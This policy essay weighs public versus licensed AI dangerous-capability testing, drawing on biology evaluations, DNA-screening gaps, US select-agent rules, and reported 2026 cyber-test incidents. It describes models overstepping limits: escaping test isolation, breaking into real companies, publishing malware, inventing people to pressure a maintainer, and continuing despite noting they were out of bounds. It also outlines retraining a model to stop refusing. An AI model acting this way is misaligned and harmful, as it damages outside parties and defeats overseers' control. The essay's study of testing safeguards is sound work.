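Some substitute tests are so far removed from the threat that it is unclear what score would be dangerous. SecureBio wrote a set of "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, intended as a weak substitute for questions about new weapons. Its researchers expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude Opus 4 scored 45% and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%. Anthropic could not set a threshold for danger, so it used the test only as a rough check on whether the new model was much better than the old one.

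A public body could help by giving a few models both the harmless questions and a secret set about real threats, then publishing only whether the two scores are correlated. If they are, private testers could rely on the harmless version with more confidence; if not, the argument for reserving the realistic version for government would be stronger. The comparison could use only written questions, since laboratory experiments with real pathogens have their own rules.

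### Training a model to be more dangerous

OpenAI went further before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. The version it had taught to refuse scored zero on one set of questions about biological threats, but attackers could retrain the published model, so the company also tested retrained versions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to imitate what a skilled attacker with a computing budget of millions of dollars might do. The company trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it to do better at biology with the help of a web browser.

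OpenAI compared the retrained model with the original gpt-oss, other companies' open-weight models, and its own closed model o3 without its refusals. The retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 and scored roughly three to five points higher than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with a browser. Most of the improvement came from ending the refusals and adding the browser. The model still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that weakness.

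According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards making a known threat. The result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the original weights. The company did not release the retrained version and described its methods only in outline.

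This may not have been the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training material was limited, their tools were simple and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins. They did not retrain the rival models, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. They also warn against judging each release only by how little it adds to what is already available, because a series of open-weight models could reach a dangerous level in steps that each look small.

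The case for confinement is much stronger here than for a question set. OpenAI deliberately made a model that was better at risky biology and refused almost nothing. Anyone who stole it would not have needed the money and expertise that the exercise was meant to simulate. A theft in 2025 would have done limited harm, because the model was roughly as capable as o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its High threshold. Repeating the exercise on a much stronger model could produce a model that should never leave a secure site.

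But if companies had been forbidden to do this work, OpenAI could have either published the weights without knowing what an attacker might do with them or waited for a public evaluator to find out. The evaluator would have needed similar computing power and training software, and probably OpenAI's engineers, to match the company's effort. A ban on private retraining would therefore make sense only if it also stopped companies from releasing weights until someone else had done the test. Requiring companies to keep the retrained model under high security and delete it afterwards would address the theft risk more directly.

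### Gaps in DNA-order screening

Microsoft's study created new hazardous information, though it did not make a model more capable. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether an order matches something dangerous. In late 2023, Microsoft researchers began using AI protein-design tools to produce altered versions of hazardous proteins on a computer. They sent the designs to four developers of screening software. The software missed hundreds of potentially dangerous ones, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). After the developers updated their products, each product missed only a few percent.

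This study compared the software before and after the updates and had no human participants. It did not show that the altered proteins would work. A later laboratory study tested this with harmless proteins, and its results suggested that the design tools might not be good enough to preserve a protein's function while getting past the updated software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, cite that study and report that updated screening software remained largely effective in a further round of tests. They expect it to become less effective as design tools improve.

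Microsoft borrowed its approach to secrecy from computer security. It worked confidentially for ten months with partners, including DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations, and delayed publication until fixes were widely in use, according to its *When AI Meets Biology*. The journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for others to reproduce, The Tech (2025) reports. The researchers then arranged for a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, to hold the sensitive data and code. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and purpose, and an expert committee reviews each request. Approved users sign an agreement and may get access to only some tiers of the material.

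A public monopoly would have kept the designs away from Microsoft and its private partners during those months, but it would have left the gap open until a government team or an attacker found it. Unlike the HAWK signature scheme, this software was already protecting real orders. Private suppliers had to install the fixes, so some of them would have needed to learn about the problem no matter who discovered it. The arrangement at *Science* also shows that outsiders can check sensitive work without it being made public, although they have to trust the committee's judgement about who gets access.

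### Too easy and too opaque

In June 2025 Epoch AI examined the biological testing of eight companies and found it inadequate. Four of them, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had published nothing about such tests. Effort varied widely among the others. Anthropic reported ten tests for Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Companies seldom ran one another's private tests, so readers could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial.

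Epoch AI's first complaint was that the public question sets quickly became too easy for models. A high score on an easy test may mean very little, although a low score is reassuring. The virology test partly avoids this problem, because even the best models in mid-2026 got almost half of it wrong. Anthropic had nonetheless dismissed it as saturated a year earlier, because its models had passed the expert average that it used as a threshold. The test could still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but Anthropic had no higher score at which it would change its decision.

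The second complaint was secrecy. Companies can argue that publishing a full rubric for judging weapons plans would help people seeking such weapons, and Epoch AI partly agrees. It sees much less justification for leaving out the range of possible scores, who did the testing, or how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability. Because the companies have a conflict of interest, Epoch AI suggests putting more trust in third parties, including both government institutes and private organisations such as SecureBio and RAND.

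Sceptics also objected that none of the tests addressed hands-on skill or access to a laboratory. The 2025 laboratory trial has since partly answered the point about hands-on skill. Epoch AI thought the sceptics might be overstating the importance of manual skill. Despite its criticisms, it considered Anthropic's stricter safeguards largely justified, because the tests were too weak to rule out the danger.

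SecureBio's remedy is to give more outside testers access. In its 2026 proposals, it asks the US government to require an independent biological evaluation of any model the government buys or uses. Developers that submit their models and deal with the risks found would receive some protection from lawsuits. SecureBio also wants standard tests, so that a score means the same thing for every model, and a national system that keeps advanced biological abilities from unverified users by default. SecureBio tests models itself, so it would probably benefit from the evaluation requirement.

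These proposals conflict with confinement because they would increase the number of organisations that handle models with reduced safeguards. They would leave policymakers to decide who can declare a model dangerous and what should happen next. Virginia has taken a cautious step in this direction with a 2026 law that ordered a study of a scheme in which companies would volunteer their systems for checks by expert bodies and earn a seal of approval if they passed.

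## The cyber tests of 2026 that reached real systems

A biological test can do harm if someone steals its files, but a cyber test can do harm while it is running. The model works as an agent, taking hundreds of steps on a computer without a person directing each one, and that computer may be connected to the outside world. Between 21 July and 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that models under test had acted against outsiders. One case happened inside a company, one in a contractor's test environment and one at a public body, so the cases allow a rough comparison of private and public testing.

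### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could exploit software flaws so that it could choose safeguards for them. For these tests, it reduced the models' refusals and did not use the misuse filters that protect its public products. It also did not run its software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

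OpenAI did not intend the models to have access to the open internet. The models found previously unknown flaws in their isolation, and agents working on separate tasks began leaving messages for one another. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved between 7 and 13 July. Some agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test.

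The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and gained credentials for the company's messaging system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in late July that they also got into one account on each of four other services. Within OpenAI, they took control of a research cluster. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal system, but the staff who repaired it did not understand what the agents had been doing, and the tests resumed. The agents began targeting Hugging Face around 10 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

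OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and published a full report on 26 August. It also let two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, work on its premises for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, apart from the exceptions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing that mattered to the conclusions.

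The company paused some training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

### Anthropic and Irregular

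Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July. By the next day it had found three incidents across six runs, the earliest in April. All three involved test environments built by Irregular, a security firm that several AI companies hire.

In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic ran them before release to learn what safeguards a model would need. It therefore left off its misuse classifiers, but the models kept their safety training. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

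In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

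Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and made the matter public on 30 July. The two it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the original search had missed. This brought the total to seven runs. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

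In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite plenty of evidence against it. In a simulated repeat of its case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

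Other Irregular customers were affected too. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had exploited a real website from Irregular's environment, and The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Meta's models also reached outside systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account that each of the first three incidents came from a different scenario.

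Anthropic stopped outside cyber testing of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and had resumed it by 31 August. The company now has a monitor that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen.

### The AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one. It ran seven models 122 times in all, with the developers' cyber classifiers disabled. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it gave the models internet access on purpose, so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

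AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and the outcome depended on human vigilance.

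The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and it stopped the runs within about an hour. The institute published its report a week later. It also paused its highest-risk cyber tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute had scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour by the time the report came out.

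AISI promised tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of tests, and better test design. On 1 October, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and could resume most testing. It was soon testing stronger models. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the institute had built.

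### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Dividing the incidents by the runs makes the public body look by far the worst.

| Count | Runs with an incident | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 | 122 runs | 1 in 12 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 1 | 35 runs | 1 in 35 |
| Anthropic, July review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 |
| Anthropic, September review | 7 | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million |

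The last two rows show the problem with this. Anthropic's rate fell almost 3,000-fold between July and September, even though the company had found one more incident, because it had searched far more records, including many unrelated to cyber testing. AISI's total covers only the exercise that went wrong. A closer match would be the number of times Anthropic ran the scenarios that failed, which it has not published. Irregular says that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations" led to an incident, but that rate is based on yet another kind of total. OpenAI has given no comparable figure.

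The organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which a model got into somebody else's systems. AISI counted any action beyond the scope of the test, including failed attacks and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, opening accounts with outside services. AISI's most serious case might not count under Anthropic's definition, because the attack failed.

The tests also differed in access and difficulty. AISI's models had an open connection from the start, whereas OpenAI's had to break out. ComplexDiscovery classes the AISI case as a failure of authorisation because the models had access but no permission for what they did with it. Some of AISI's instructions also misled models into thinking the task had no permitted solution, which probably encouraged them to look elsewhere. The runs were not independent of one another either. At AISI, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier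 one had left behind, and four of Anthropic's first six runs hit the same company.

To compare the sites fairly, researchers would have to give each one the same models, tasks and internet access, and count the results the same way. They could use harmless targets for this comparison.

### Whether public status makes testing safer

The best evidence for public testing is the speed of AISI's response. AISI, which also did the least harm, took three days to notice its problem. OpenAI took about nine days from the first moves against Hugging Face, or nearly two months from the first forbidden internet access. Anthropic took between three and seven months for the incidents it has dated.

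Some of this was luck. AISI had no system monitoring the test itself. Its alarm came from general security monitoring that happened to pick up odd traffic, and an agent that drew less attention might have gone on for longer. AISI also depended on a stranger to reject the malicious code.

AISI had already warned in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, published in August 2025, that testing agents without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. In April 2026 it reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out which organisation was running it. Yet open internet access remained standard in its cyber tests, and the institute concedes that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. Public laboratories that handle pathogens have also had accidents, so a lapse at a public institute is not surprising.

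A supporter of public testing could reply that companies work under commercial pressure. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which leaves little time to check whether a made-up company name belongs to a real company. AISI has no product to launch. But the pressure comes from the release date, and under a public monopoly it would fall on the public tester, unless a law let that tester delay the release.

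Commercial interest also explains little about the mistakes themselves. AISI allowed internet access because it wanted a realistic test, and OpenAI and Anthropic removed safeguards for much the same reason. All three lacked live monitoring that could have caught the behaviour early. AISI's public status did not prevent its incident. It may have helped AISI respond and disclose, but that is a guess based on one public case.

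### Whether the events argue for fewer sites

If testing took place at fewer sites, there would be fewer places where someone could leave a connection open. The sites would also be easier to inspect, and fewer teams would have to learn the same lesson separately, as those at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI did.

The Irregular case supports the opposite conclusion. Several companies had already concentrated some of their testing at one specialist firm, and faults in its environment then exposed outsiders to models from all of them. A single public site would have the same weakness on a larger scale.

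Closing sites would also do little to prevent incidents if the same runs moved elsewhere. Before a release, Irregular runs at least thousands of simulations. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, 50,000 runs will produce about five incidents wherever they take place.

A more basic problem is that confining tests to public institutions would not cover the training of models. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another in May, during training, and first got onto the internet before the tests that led to the break-in began. Anthropic had to pause some of its riskier training for several weeks. If a law moved all dangerous-capability tests to public institutions, companies would still train the same models on the same kind of infrastructure, but with fewer staff experienced in containing them.

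Having several testers also helped reveal the problem. Anthropic found its incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one, and AISI then saw similar behaviour in models from both companies. In follow-up experiments, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Their results for other companies' models were similar but less pronounced.

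AISI's highest-risk cyber tests stopped for about two months. Companies resumed testing sooner, some with outside evaluators. If AISI had been the only body allowed to run such tests, developers would have had to delay their models until October or release them without that testing.

### Standards for every tester

The alternative is to let both public and private bodies test, but hold them all to the same security rules. A similar arrangement began to appear within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for testing unreleased Claude models with reduced cyber safeguards. The company has asked every organisation that does this testing to adopt them, and says it follows them itself.

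Under these practices, tests run without internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each one. The tester also has the model try to escape the test environment, under close supervision and preferably inside a second isolated environment. The tester checks that every task has a solution. The instructions state what the model may and may not touch as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". A monitor given these limits watches the model throughout the run. If the model crosses them, the monitor ends the test and alerts a person.

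The published accounts give a fair idea of what each measure might have achieved.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet by default, checked before each test | Not enough, since the models broke through the isolation | Anthropic believes it would have prevented the incidents | Would have blocked the route to outsiders, with some loss of realism |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | OpenAI's current monitor would have raised the alarm over a day before the break-in | Anthropic's new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour | Could have flagged or blocked the actions sooner |
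| A check that each task has a solution | Likely to help: 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had ever solved | Likely to help: some models strayed after failing to reach their target | Some help, though models also strayed when they had what they needed |
| Clear limits in the instructions | Doubtful: some agents noted that they were out of bounds and carried on | Likely to help: the instructions set no limits on where to look | Might have helped: the instructions did not say how to use the internet |

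No single measure would have been enough in all three cases. OpenAI had tested the isolation of its test environment and thought it was sound. Monitoring is also difficult because cyber tests are full of behaviour that looks like an attack, and Irregular says that existing tools flag most of it. Anthropic tried a different monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the targets as simulated. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

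Strict isolation can make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers have it, and a model cut off from its usual tools may look weaker than it is, which would widen the elicitation gap. A standard could allow access to an approved list of sites, or require the tester to justify each exception, as AISI now does. OpenAI found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. But a tester who kept those instructions and that software would learn less about what an attacker could do without them.

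Anthropic's practices cover cyber tests, but other evaluations can also reach real systems. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October 2026, agents run by Trajectory Labs, a private evaluator, probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents reached no private data. Trajectory Labs was carrying out an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, so a rule limited to cyber tests might not have applied. It would be safer to base the rule on what the model can do and what it can reach.

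For now, most of this depends on agreements and promises. Anthropic can refuse access to a tester that ignores its practices, which gives it power over the people who are supposed to check its work, including public bodies, and nobody has similar power over Anthropic. OpenAI has said it will bring together national institutes, evaluators and other companies to agree on shared practices, and Irregular plans a white paper, but neither can force anyone to comply. A binding standard would need an inspector who does not run the tests, and a duty to report incidents promptly to that inspector and to the people affected. The reporting duty may be more urgent, because at least two of the organisations Claude broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them.

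## The US select-agent programme

American law requires inspections and accident reports from laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Congress passed the first version in 1996, after someone unlawfully obtained plague bacteria by mail order, according to *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017), a report by the Government Accountability Office. That version covered only shipments between laboratories. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress extended the law to possession and use, so a laboratory now needs permission even to store a sample.

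The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that, outside this programme, no overarching federal law on laboratory safety carries enforceable penalties. Most other controls are conditions of federal funding and seldom apply to private research. The select-agent rules apply to companies regardless of who funds the work, which makes them a closer model for a law on AI testing.

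### From the list to the penalties

Two agencies run the programme. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, handles threats to animals and plants. They must review the list of select agents at least every two years, considering how severe each agent's effects are, how it spreads and whether treatments exist. In 2017 the list had 66 entries, including anthrax, Ebola and ricin. Thirteen were in a top tier, for agents whose deliberate misuse could do the most damage.

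To register, a laboratory states which agents it wants, who will have access, what they will do and in which rooms. It also names an official responsible for compliance. Inspectors visit before the agency issues a certificate, which lasts up to three years. Registration can be slow. Of the 15 applications under review in 2024, 12 had arrived in earlier years, two of them in 2019, according to the Federal Select Agent Program. Registered laboratories also need approval for changes such as a new line of work, and the agencies approved 960 amendments that year.

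The FBI searches its records on everyone who wants access, looking for legal bars such as a serious criminal conviction. Each approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people had one at the end of 2024. The FBI identified 18 people that year whom the law barred.

Laboratories must write a security plan and a safety plan, train their staff and keep records. A few kinds of experiment need separate permission, including some that would make a pathogen resistant to drugs. In 2024 the agencies received and approved two such requests, both involving a toxin. Sending an agent to another laboratory also needs approval. The agencies authorised 231 transfers, and laboratories completed 188.

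The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024. According to GAO, inspecting a simple laboratory may take one or two inspectors a day, while inspecting a large one can take ten inspectors a couple of weeks.

Laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. A release can be a needlestick injury or a spill outside a safety cabinet, and 190 of the release reports came from unregistered places such as diagnostic laboratories. Nobody fell ill. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping.

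If a laboratory breaks the rules, the agencies can agree a plan of corrections with it, suspend or revoke its registration, or refer it to investigators who can seek fines. They refer possible crimes to the FBI. In 2024 the agencies did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and they referred one laboratory for a possible fine. The programme treats the small number of problems as evidence that most laboratories comply, but a lenient regulator would produce similar figures.

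In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports and twice found a problem that needed immediate action, though the full figures for that year are not out yet. A lapse in government funding limited the program's work for 43 days and made 19 reports late. Registered laboratories can keep working while they wait for a report, but if only a public body could test AI models, a similar lapse might stop the testing itself.

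### Who may hold the agents

At the end of 2024 the programme had 230 registered entities, each of which may run several laboratories.

| Type of owner | Registered entities | Share | Approvals for individual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and colleges | 82 | 36% | 3,517 |
| State and local government | 66 | 29% | 972 |
| Companies | 39 | 17% | 1,221 |
| Federal government | 31 | 13% | 2,763 |
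| Private nonprofits | 12 | 5% | 752 |

The approvals add up to more than 8,902 because some people have access at several places.

The programme is a precedent for licensing rather than for a public monopoly. Companies and nonprofits hold 51 of the registrations, and some of the universities are private. Federal laboratories are fewer but larger, and account for 30% of the approvals. Smallpox is an exception, because international rules confine it to two sites.

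Government dominates the work that needs the strictest containment. Of the eight entities with laboratories at the highest biosafety level, five are federal, two are academic and one is a nonprofit. The rules do not bar companies from running such laboratories, so expense and a lack of commercial demand probably keep them out.

Even without a ban, licensing may also reduce the number of sites. Registrations fell from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024. The three entities that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but it is unclear how many others left because the rules were burdensome.

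### Failures at government laboratories

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory in Maryland had sent them. The scientist died in 2008, before any trial, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted insider at a public institution. Neither a check for criminal convictions nor a rule that only government laboratories may hold anthrax would necessarily have stopped such a person.

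In June 2014, staff at a CDC laboratory sent anthrax samples to colleagues, wrongly believing they had killed the bacteria. Dozens of employees may have been exposed. Weeks later the CDC disclosed that another of its laboratories had contaminated a mild bird flu sample with a deadly strain and sent it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. Nobody fell ill in either case, but the incidents embarrassed the CDC as both a regulator and the owner of the two laboratories.

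Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, made a similar mistake for much longer. In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that the site had sent live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories around the world over 12 years. Staff there had also thought the bacteria were dead. Nobody was infected. Army investigators could not trace the failure to a single point, GAO later reported.

Inspections had not prevented any of this. The programme told GAO that laboratories were responsible for verifying their own procedures. Its inspectors spent a lot of time counting vials and reconciling names across records, such as "Rob" in one and "Robert" in another. Experts consulted by GAO thought counting vials did little even to guard against theft, because a thief could take part of a sample and grow more. In 2017 the agencies added requirements for laboratories to validate their methods of killing agents.

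The mistakes in 2014 and 2015 resemble the one made by Anthropic and Irregular, who believed their test environment had no internet access. In each case, people relied on a barrier without checking that it was there. An inspector of AI testers would need to test the barrier, not just read the plan that describes it.

Private laboratories have made this kind of mistake too. In November 2016 the Department of Homeland Security discovered that one had repeatedly sent a toxic form of ricin to a government training centre since 2011. These cases are not enough to determine whether public or private laboratories are safer. That would require comparing accident rates at laboratories doing similar work, but the programme's annual report does not break releases down by type of owner.

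### Whether federal laboratories got easier treatment

The CDC and APHIS own laboratories that the programme regulates. The Center for Public Integrity (2017) overstated the problem slightly when it described federal agencies as deciding for themselves whether their own work was safe. The inspectors generally worked in a different chain of command from the laboratories, and the two agencies had agreed to lead some of each other's inspections.

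Although APHIS had agreed that the CDC would lead inspections of Department of Agriculture laboratories, APHIS led at least three of them in 2015, including one at its own laboratory. Officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

In December 2017 the agencies adopted a procedure under which each leads the inspections of the other's laboratories, and both check before and after every visit that this rule is followed. They also commissioned an outside review of their independence. GAO now lists all 11 of its own recommendations as implemented. Britain avoids much of this conflict of interest by giving oversight to a separate health and safety agency.

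Some formal differences between public and private laboratories remain. The FBI vets both private institutions and the people who work in them, but at government institutions it vets only the people. The programme can refer a serious violation by a federal laboratory to another inspector general, presumably the one for the department that owns the laboratory. A fine may also matter less to a laboratory that runs on public money. Losing its registration would matter, but a regulator might hesitate to close a national laboratory.

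None of this proves that inspectors were more lenient with federal laboratories, since they have been lenient with other laboratories too. In 2008 GAO reported that the CDC had approved two laboratories at the highest biosafety level despite weak perimeter security. One had a window looking into the room where staff handled the agents. To settle the question, the programme would have to publish its findings and penalties by type of owner, adjusted for the size and risk of each laboratory. For AI, the simplest precaution would be to keep the body that licenses testers separate from any public body that runs tests.

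### What an AI licence would control

The select-agent rules apply to a physical thing that somebody possesses, whereas an AI licence could apply to a model's weights, a version of the model with reduced safeguards, or the test transcripts.

A model's weights are the closest match to a select agent, since nobody can run the model without them. But a developer uses the same weights to serve ordinary customers, so a rule on possession would require every data centre that runs the product to register. The rule would also be unworkable for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

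A safeguard-reduced version is a narrower target and is more dangerous if stolen. Sometimes it is a separate file, like the copy of gpt-oss that OpenAI retrained to be better at biology. At other times the tester uses the ordinary model with a filter switched off, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.5. With no separate file to register, the licence would have to cover permission to use the model without its filter.

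Transcripts of AI tests are information, whereas the select-agent rules cover pathogens, toxins and some genetic material, but not written accounts of experiments. Most transcripts would also be harmless, including the many in which the model fails. Requiring licensed testers to sort and protect their records would make more sense than making possession of a transcript an offence.

Of the three, access to a safeguard-reduced model seems the best thing to license, with rules for the weights and transcripts attached to the licence. The law would still have to define which models it covers.

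Scientists generally know what a pathogen does before they put it on the list. Someone has to test a new AI model to learn what it can do, and the licence would restrict that testing. Listing models by name would also be slow. The agencies proposed their latest changes to the pathogen list in January 2024 and finalised them in December. Over a similar period, open-weight models could overtake a newly listed closed model.

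The select-agent rules contain a partial solution. A diagnostic laboratory doesn't need to register before it examines a patient's sample. If it finds a select agent, it must report the find and then either register, pass the sample to a registered laboratory or destroy it. Registered and unregistered laboratories together reported 1,484 such finds in 2024. Under a similar rule for AI, any developer could run basic tests on its own model, but would need a licence to test further once the model passed a set score. A developer would be unlikely to destroy an expensive model, so it would either get the licence or hand the remaining tests to a licence holder. Public institutions would still need to retest models, to catch developers that kept scores low by using weak tests.

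Britain and Canada regulate all potentially hazardous pathogens and activities instead of relying on a short list. A similar AI law could cover any attempt to get weapons-related biological information from a model running without its safeguards. It would not need a new entry for each model, but testers and lawyers would argue about what counted as weapons-related.

### Moving the other rules to AI

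The remaining parts of the regime are easier to copy, though some would do less than they do in biology.

| Rule for select agents | Possible rule for AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of the site, staff and work | A licence for each tester, covering named kinds of test | Work may run on rented computers in several places |
| FBI checks on individuals | The same checks on anyone with access | A clean record does not rule out an insider |
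| Security and safety plans | Plans for isolation, monitoring and records | The plan may not match the real system |
| Permission for certain experiments | Permission before training a model to be more dangerous | Anyone can do this in private with an open-weight model |
| Approval of transfers | Approval before sharing weights or unfiltered access | The sender keeps a copy |
| Reports of theft, loss and release | Reports of leaks and of models acting outside a test | Nobody may notice a stolen copy |
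| Suspension, revocation and fines | The same | Revocation cannot recall copies that have already spread |

The largest difference between pathogens and AI model files is how easily they can be copied. Pathogens reproduce, but a thief who takes a little anthrax still needs a laboratory and the skill to grow it. A copied file works as well as the original, and nothing goes missing from the store, so counting files would be even less useful for detecting theft than counting vials.

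Computers do make it possible to limit how fast files leave. As an invented example, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and a test site limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second. Copying the weights out would take a little over nine days, giving a monitor a fair chance of noticing, but a 10-megabyte file of transcripts would leave in eight seconds. A licence should therefore probably use traffic limits to protect weights and tightly control who can open transcripts.

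AI also has an advantage over biology because a tester can use a model without holding a copy. The developer keeps the weights, gives the tester access over a network and can withdraw that access at any time. A regulator could approve the access instead of a shipment. This would leave fewer copies to steal, but the law would have to require developers to give licensed testers access.

If an AI regulator took years over an application, as the select-agent programme sometimes has, the model would be out of date by the time it decided. A licence would therefore have to cover a tester for several years and many models, with quick approval for unusual work. The cost need not be prohibitive. The CDC and APHIS spent about $26.5 million on the programme in fiscal 2016, when it covered 276 laboratories, or roughly $96,000 per laboratory. Inspectors of AI testers might command higher salaries, but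 there would be far fewer testers to inspect than there are laboratories.

A licence could also miss useful items that are not on the list. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, found that the two departments that oversee select agents had sold 1,316 unneeded pieces of laboratory equipment over four fiscal years without assessing whether buyers could use them to make weapons. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* reports that GAO's investigators used fictitious identities to get four items that experts considered a biosecurity risk. In AI testing, the comparable leftovers are the scaffolds and training data that helped a tester draw out a dangerous ability. A tester could delete the model at the end of a project, as its licence required, and still have most of what it needed to repeat the work on another model.

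## Oversight of gain-of-function research

The select-agent rules govern who may hold a dangerous pathogen, while other American policies govern experiments that could make one more dangerous. Gain-of-function research gives a biological agent new or stronger properties, and much of it is ordinary laboratory work. The controversy is about a small part of it, in which scientists make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease so they can learn how that might happen in nature. Some AI testers also increase a dangerous ability to measure it, as OpenAI did when it retrained gpt-oss, so these policies look like a natural model for restricting that work.

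### From bird flu to the 2025 order

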